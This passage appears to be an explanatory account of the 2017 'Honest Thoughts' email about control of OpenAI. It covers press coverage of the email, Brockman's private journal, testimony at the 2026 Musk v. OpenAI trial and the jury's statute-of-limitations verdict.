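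However, this reverses the order of the email, which discusses Musk first and at greater length. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that a specific structure would give him too much power, while they told Altman that they did not understand what he wanted. Transformer did not report that they also praised Altman's answers as "deep and correct" and credited him with restraining Musk.

The Associated Press gave a more balanced account, which ABC News published as *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. It covered the warning to Musk, the questions to Altman, and Musk's suggestion that they continue as a nonprofit, which OpenAI's commentary had left out. The agency disclosed its licensing agreement with OpenAI. Its one imprecise claim is that the 2017 power struggle led to Altman becoming CEO, since he took the post only in 2019, after Musk had left.

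Some journalists focused more on why OpenAI published the emails. Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk’s emails* called the company's aim "pretty clear" and described the December post as an expanded version of the March one, meant to have a similar effect. Musk had dropped his state suit about three months after the March post, but he gave no reason, so it is not known whether the post caused him to drop it. His federal suit continued after the December post.

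Others accepted more of OpenAI's story than the emails support. According to Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI releases emails showing Elon Musk asked for control of the company*, the emails show that going for-profit was originally Musk's idea. Musk had questioned the nonprofit structure as early as 2015, but by July 2017 Brockman and Sutskever agreed with him and were also planning a for-profit. Musk's lawyers made the opposite mistake by blaming the idea on Brockman and Altman.

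In online discussions of the emails, some people worried about AI safety were troubled less by Sutskever and Brockman's questions to Altman than by his reaction, which was to question whether he could trust them. This criticism is reasonable, but it relies on Zilis's secondhand report and benefits from hindsight, since readers in 2024 knew the board had tried to fire Altman.

Another criticism is that all four founders feared one company would control AGI, yet sped up the race by setting up a competitor. Sutskever and Brockman asked who should control AGI but assumed that OpenAI should try to build it. The founders' answer was the one Altman had given Musk in 2015, that someone other than Google should build AGI first. That answer depends on the new competitor having its own safeguards against one person taking control, and in September 2017 the founders had not agreed on any.

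### Common errors about the email

Sutskever and Brockman both signed the email and presented its concerns as shared. The most common mistake is to credit it to Sutskever alone, as Straight Arrow News did when it described him writing back to reject Musk's plan. The mistake is understandable, because Sutskever sent the email from his own account and parts of it are plainly in his voice, with phrases such as "Greg and I" and "my strong sense". He probably drafted at least those parts.

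Some retellings name Trevor Blackwell, another founding member of OpenAI, as a co-author, but he did not sign the email and is not listed as a recipient.

Sutskever and Brockman wrote the phrase "AGI dictatorship" in September 2017. They said Musk feared that Hassabis could create one, but the wording is theirs. Other retellings date the phrase to 2016 or attribute it to Musk, probably through confusion with his February 2016 email about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", which his lawyers attached as Exhibit 7 to the same complaint.

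## Brockman's journal, the 2026 trial and the verdict

Brockman kept a private journal during the 2017 talks. Musk's lawyers obtained it in discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. The journal is some of the best evidence of whether he signed "Honest Thoughts" out of principle or self-interest, because he was not writing for Musk, Altman or a court. Piedmont Exedra reported that the entries for six weeks of August and September alone fill about a hundred typed pages. Brockman testified that the journal was a "stream of thought" in which he tried to "puzzle things out", and that it contained contradictory statements. So any one line may record an idea he soon dropped.

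### Money and control in the journal

In one entry, Brockman asked whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. He wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Fortune (2026) dates the entry to September 2017 and Local News Matters dates it to August, but Musk's terms were evidently still on offer in either month.

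So Brockman had at least two reasons to refuse Musk, and one of them was money. Under the shareholdings he and Sutskever proposed that September, his 11.01% would have been worth $1 billion once the company was worth about $9 billion. His other reason, "our ability to choose", is closer to the email's worry about control, though it concerns the founders' own freedom rather than the danger to everyone else.

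Brockman's notes of 6 November, seven weeks after the email, record what he, Sutskever and Altman wanted once the talks had failed. By then Musk was pressing them to merge OpenAI into Tesla. Altman told the other two that if they weren't going to be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp". His enthusiasm for the nonprofit in September had evidently become conditional on theirs. Sutskever had "some pref for b-corp" but said he could be happy with a nonprofit. After he and Sutskever had breakfast, Brockman recorded their conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp". Later he wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out".

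Brockman also ranked their options: first a B-corp with an "appropriate control structure", then a nonprofit with a lot of funding, then quitting to do something of their own. This is modest evidence that the email's concern was sincere, since he still attached a condition about control when writing privately. But he did not say what "appropriate" meant, and any structure without Musk would have left more power for Brockman and his two colleagues.

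### The January 2026 ruling and OpenAI's reply

The journal mattered legally because donors have few rights over money they have given away. If they dislike what a charity does later, they can usually only stop donating. According to Fortune, fraud is an exception, so Musk had to show that his co-founders were lying to him when he donated. His lawyers quoted the November notes in a court filing as proof that his co-founders "secretly had other plans".

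On 15 January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied OpenAI summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. Her opinion quoted Brockman's journal, including the question about $1 billion. According to The Republic, she also cited an entry in which he wrote that maybe they "should just flip to a for profit" and that "making the money for us sounds great and all". Her ruling sent claims of fraud, constructive fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust to trial, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). She threw out the unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft but left a jury to decide whether the company had helped OpenAI breach its duties to donors.

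Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the ruling confirmed there was substantial evidence of "knowingly false assurances", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. But Gonzalez Rogers did not find that anyone had lied. On a motion for summary judgment, a judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could side with the party opposing the motion, and reads disputed evidence in that party's favor.

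OpenAI replied the next day with a post that accused Musk of cherry-picking and printed longer extracts from the November notes.

| What Musk's lawyers quoted | What OpenAI added |
|---|---|
| The conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp" | "it's not super clear how we get there" |
| If they committed to the nonprofit and were doing a B-corp three months later, "then it was a lie" | A draft of what to tell Musk instead: they had concerns and wanted "to see the fundraising landscape" |
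| Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit | The end of the sentence: "just without him" |
| It would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" | Musk had been "super supportive" of their trying to raise money |

The second addition helps OpenAI most. Musk had demanded that Brockman and Sutskever commit to the nonprofit, and OpenAI says they refused because accepting his terms and then converting would have been deceptive. The draft statement fits that account, because Brockman was looking for something true to say. On that reading, the passage about a lie gives his reason for not making a promise, whereas Musk's lawyers presented it as a sign that Brockman was hiding his plans.

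The third passage is harder for OpenAI to explain. OpenAI said that the pair's preference for a B-corp "was not a secret" and that they had shared their thinking with Musk and his staff, yet Brockman expected Musk to say, "correctly", that they had not been honest with him. Brockman may have been imagining that they had already converted OpenAI without telling Musk. The words "just without him" also weaken Musk's case somewhat, because they suggest that the secret was his exclusion from a for-profit, and he had supported creating a for-profit.

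Accounts differ on what the founders told Musk on 6 November. Fortune reports that Brockman and Altman gave him assurances at a meeting that day, while OpenAI says that nobody ever told him they had accepted his terms. Both could be true if the assurances were vague. OpenAI's post leaves out part of the November notes and does not address the entry about $1 billion.

The post adds that Musk had asked the others in the September talks to check his references with people who had worked closely with him. One of these people said that his Mars ambitions had started as a philanthropic project and become a commercial one, and that he tended to vilify people who quit his companies. If OpenAI's account is accurate, Brockman and Sutskever had more reason to doubt Musk's intentions than the single example they gave in their email.

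### Musk's testimony

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026, and Musk began testifying the next day. By then he no longer objected to for-profits as such. Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* (2026) reports that he told the nine jurors a for-profit was fine if it helped the nonprofit, but that "it can't become the main thing". His own 2017 plan would have failed this test, because the new company was to take over OpenAI's main work and he had said only that the nonprofit should still exist "in some form".

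The 2017 talks produced a table of shareholdings, detailed board terms and a registered company, so Musk's description of them as mere "brainstorming" is a poor one. He acknowledged that he had the company registered, but said it had turned out not to be needed.

Musk again described his majority as temporary. Under cross-examination he agreed that it would have given him unilateral power at first, but called this "standard practice", according to Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge. That was a fair description of ordinary startups, but Brockman and Sutskever objected that a company about to build AGI would not be one.

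Newsday (2026) reported that Musk compared the plan to Tesla, where his stake has fallen from a majority to around 15%. He still runs Tesla, however, so the comparison doesn't resolve the email's concern about who would be in charge. Altman's testimony that Musk refused to commit in a contract to giving up control is more damaging, though it is one party's word against the other's.

### The email before the jury

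Jurors heard at least part of "Honest Thoughts" on 29 April, when Musk read aloud the line "You've shown to us that absolute control is extremely important to you." According to Field, the court released the email the next day as Exhibit 158, and Musk's "final straw" reply as Exhibit 157. The Citizen's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that jurors also saw a 2017 email in which Musk called himself a "fool" for funding the others. Michigan Public (2026) reported that he stood by this on the stand, saying he "actually was a fool" whose free funding had let the others create a startup. This testimony is close to what he wrote in 2017 and clearer than the altered version in his lawyers' complaints.

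Musk told jurors that Brockman and Sutskever "were frankly not being entirely honest with me". In his view, they had gone back on an agreement and really wanted a for-profit in which they owned as much as possible. The charge of dishonesty has some basis, since the two had negotiated for weeks over shares and seats and admitted in the email that they had been willing to ignore the question of control. But Musk had known since Zilis's memo of 28 August that they considered a limit on one person's control non-negotiable. The journal gives some support to the charge that they wanted to own as much as possible. However, they had proposed a majority for Musk, and in the email they offered to give up equity to work with him.

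Brockman testified on 4 and 5 May. His lawyer, Sarah Eddy, showed the court the email's prediction that the talks about control would prove to be the highest-stakes conversation in history. He said that equity had been important but that Musk's desire for control was the problem they could not solve. He recalled that Musk had told him Hassabis should not be allowed to become the "Dictator of AGI", and he thought the same applied to Musk, as the email had argued.

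Brockman also described an August 2017 meeting at which the others would not agree to Musk's terms on control and equity. He said Musk stood up and stormed around the table, and "I actually thought he was going to hit me", according to eNCA's *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial*. If Brockman remembered the meeting correctly, the founders had resisted Musk's demands in person weeks before the email. That fits poorly with his and Sutskever's claim in September that they had been too afraid of damaging the relationship to raise their concerns, unless the August argument was mainly about equity.

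Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, focused on Brockman's money. Brockman agreed that he had paid nothing for a stake in OpenAI now worth close to $30 billion. When Molo asked about the journal, Brockman said a $1 billion outcome would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Molo asked whether he had given the other $29 billion back to the nonprofit, and Brockman conceded that he had not. The exchange shows how well Brockman did from the eventual for-profit, but it is weaker evidence about September 2017, when no one knew what OpenAI would be worth.

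He denied ever promising Musk that OpenAI would not create a for-profit subsidiary. He also said Musk's conditions after the talks included a commitment to stay for two years, and that the quarterly donations never resumed because the others did not agree.

### Altman and Sutskever on the stand

Altman testified on 12 May that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", whatever that person's intentions. He recalled a "particularly hair-raising moment" when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen if he died, and Musk spoke of leaving control to his children. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, also report Altman's view that Musk trusted only himself to make decisions that were not obvious to others. The co-founders' question matters more than Musk's answer, because whoever asked it had seen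 that a promise of good behavior from Musk would not bind his heirs.

Sutskever, who testified the day before, was in some ways the most useful witness on the 2017 talks because he had left OpenAI, Musk had not sued him, and he had once tried to remove Altman. He said that Musk did not object to a for-profit but insisted on control and a majority of the economic interests, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). He told the jury that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me". Ortutay and O'Brien's report of his testimony does not mention the email, but his account of Musk's demands matches both the email and Brockman's testimony.

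None of this gave jurors much basis for judging whether an AGI dictatorship was a realistic danger. Gonzalez Rogers had barred the lawyers from discussing catastrophe or extinction. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who testified as an expert witness for Musk, came closest to discussing dictatorship. He described a "winner-take-all" risk in which a few companies that moved first could control most of the world's economic activity. Under cross-examination he agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla was trying to build AGI.

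### The doubts about Altman in 2017 and 2023

Sutskever also testified about November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive. He confirmed writing a 52-page memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. In his October 2025 testimony, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had sent it only to the independent directors. He had spent a year gathering evidence, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and had discussed removing Altman with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, "for a long time".

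Former director Helen Toner testified that the decision began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. She described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Sutskever later signed a letter supporting Altman's return and said he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

The complaints about Altman in the 2017 email differ from those Sutskever made six years later. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they did not understand what Altman wanted, and they put their questions to him directly. They did not accuse him of lying. Sutskever did in 2023, but his evidence was largely second-hand. He said in his deposition that most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and that he had not checked with the people involved in several of the episodes she described. Brockman, who had shared Sutskever's doubts in 2017, sided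 with Altman in 2023 and resigned in protest at his removal. The email shows that Sutskever had reservations about Altman early on, but it does not show that he was bound to act on them.

Altman rejected the accusations, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He said the board had given little justification for firing him beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming (Quartz, 2026).

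### The verdict and who controls OpenAI

On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The finding was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Neither she nor the jury ruled on whether the others had deceived Musk in 2017 or whether they had refused him for the reasons they gave.

The finding was based on the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. OpenAI argued that Musk had missed a three-year deadline. He filed his federal suit in August 2024, so much of the dispute was about what he knew by August 2021. Musk testified that he had lost confidence in the others earlier but only concluded in late 2022 that they were "betraying their promise". He told jurors that suspecting a person might steal your car is different from that person having stolen it, Bloomberg reported.

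But Musk had received the four-page terms for the capped-profit company in 2018, although he testified that he had not read all of them. In 2020 he told Altman that OpenAI looked "hypocritical" after its deal with Microsoft. He said he did not sue then because Altman reassured him that OpenAI was keeping to its mission. The jury's finding means it did not accept this as a good enough reason to wait.

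Musk said he would appeal. To revive the case, he would have to overturn the finding that he sued too late. Even then, the appeal court would probably order another trial of the dispute about 2017 instead of deciding it itself.

The verdict left in place the restructuring that OpenAI had completed in October 2025. Musk had wanted the court to undo it, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and award as much as $134 billion, which he said should go to OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The original nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company by appointing its directors, though the foundation received only about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%.

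OpenAI argues that in the September 2017 call Musk agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today". He did agree to have both a nonprofit and a for-profit. But under the board terms he proposed that month, he would have appointed four of the company's seven directors, and the nonprofit would have appointed none.
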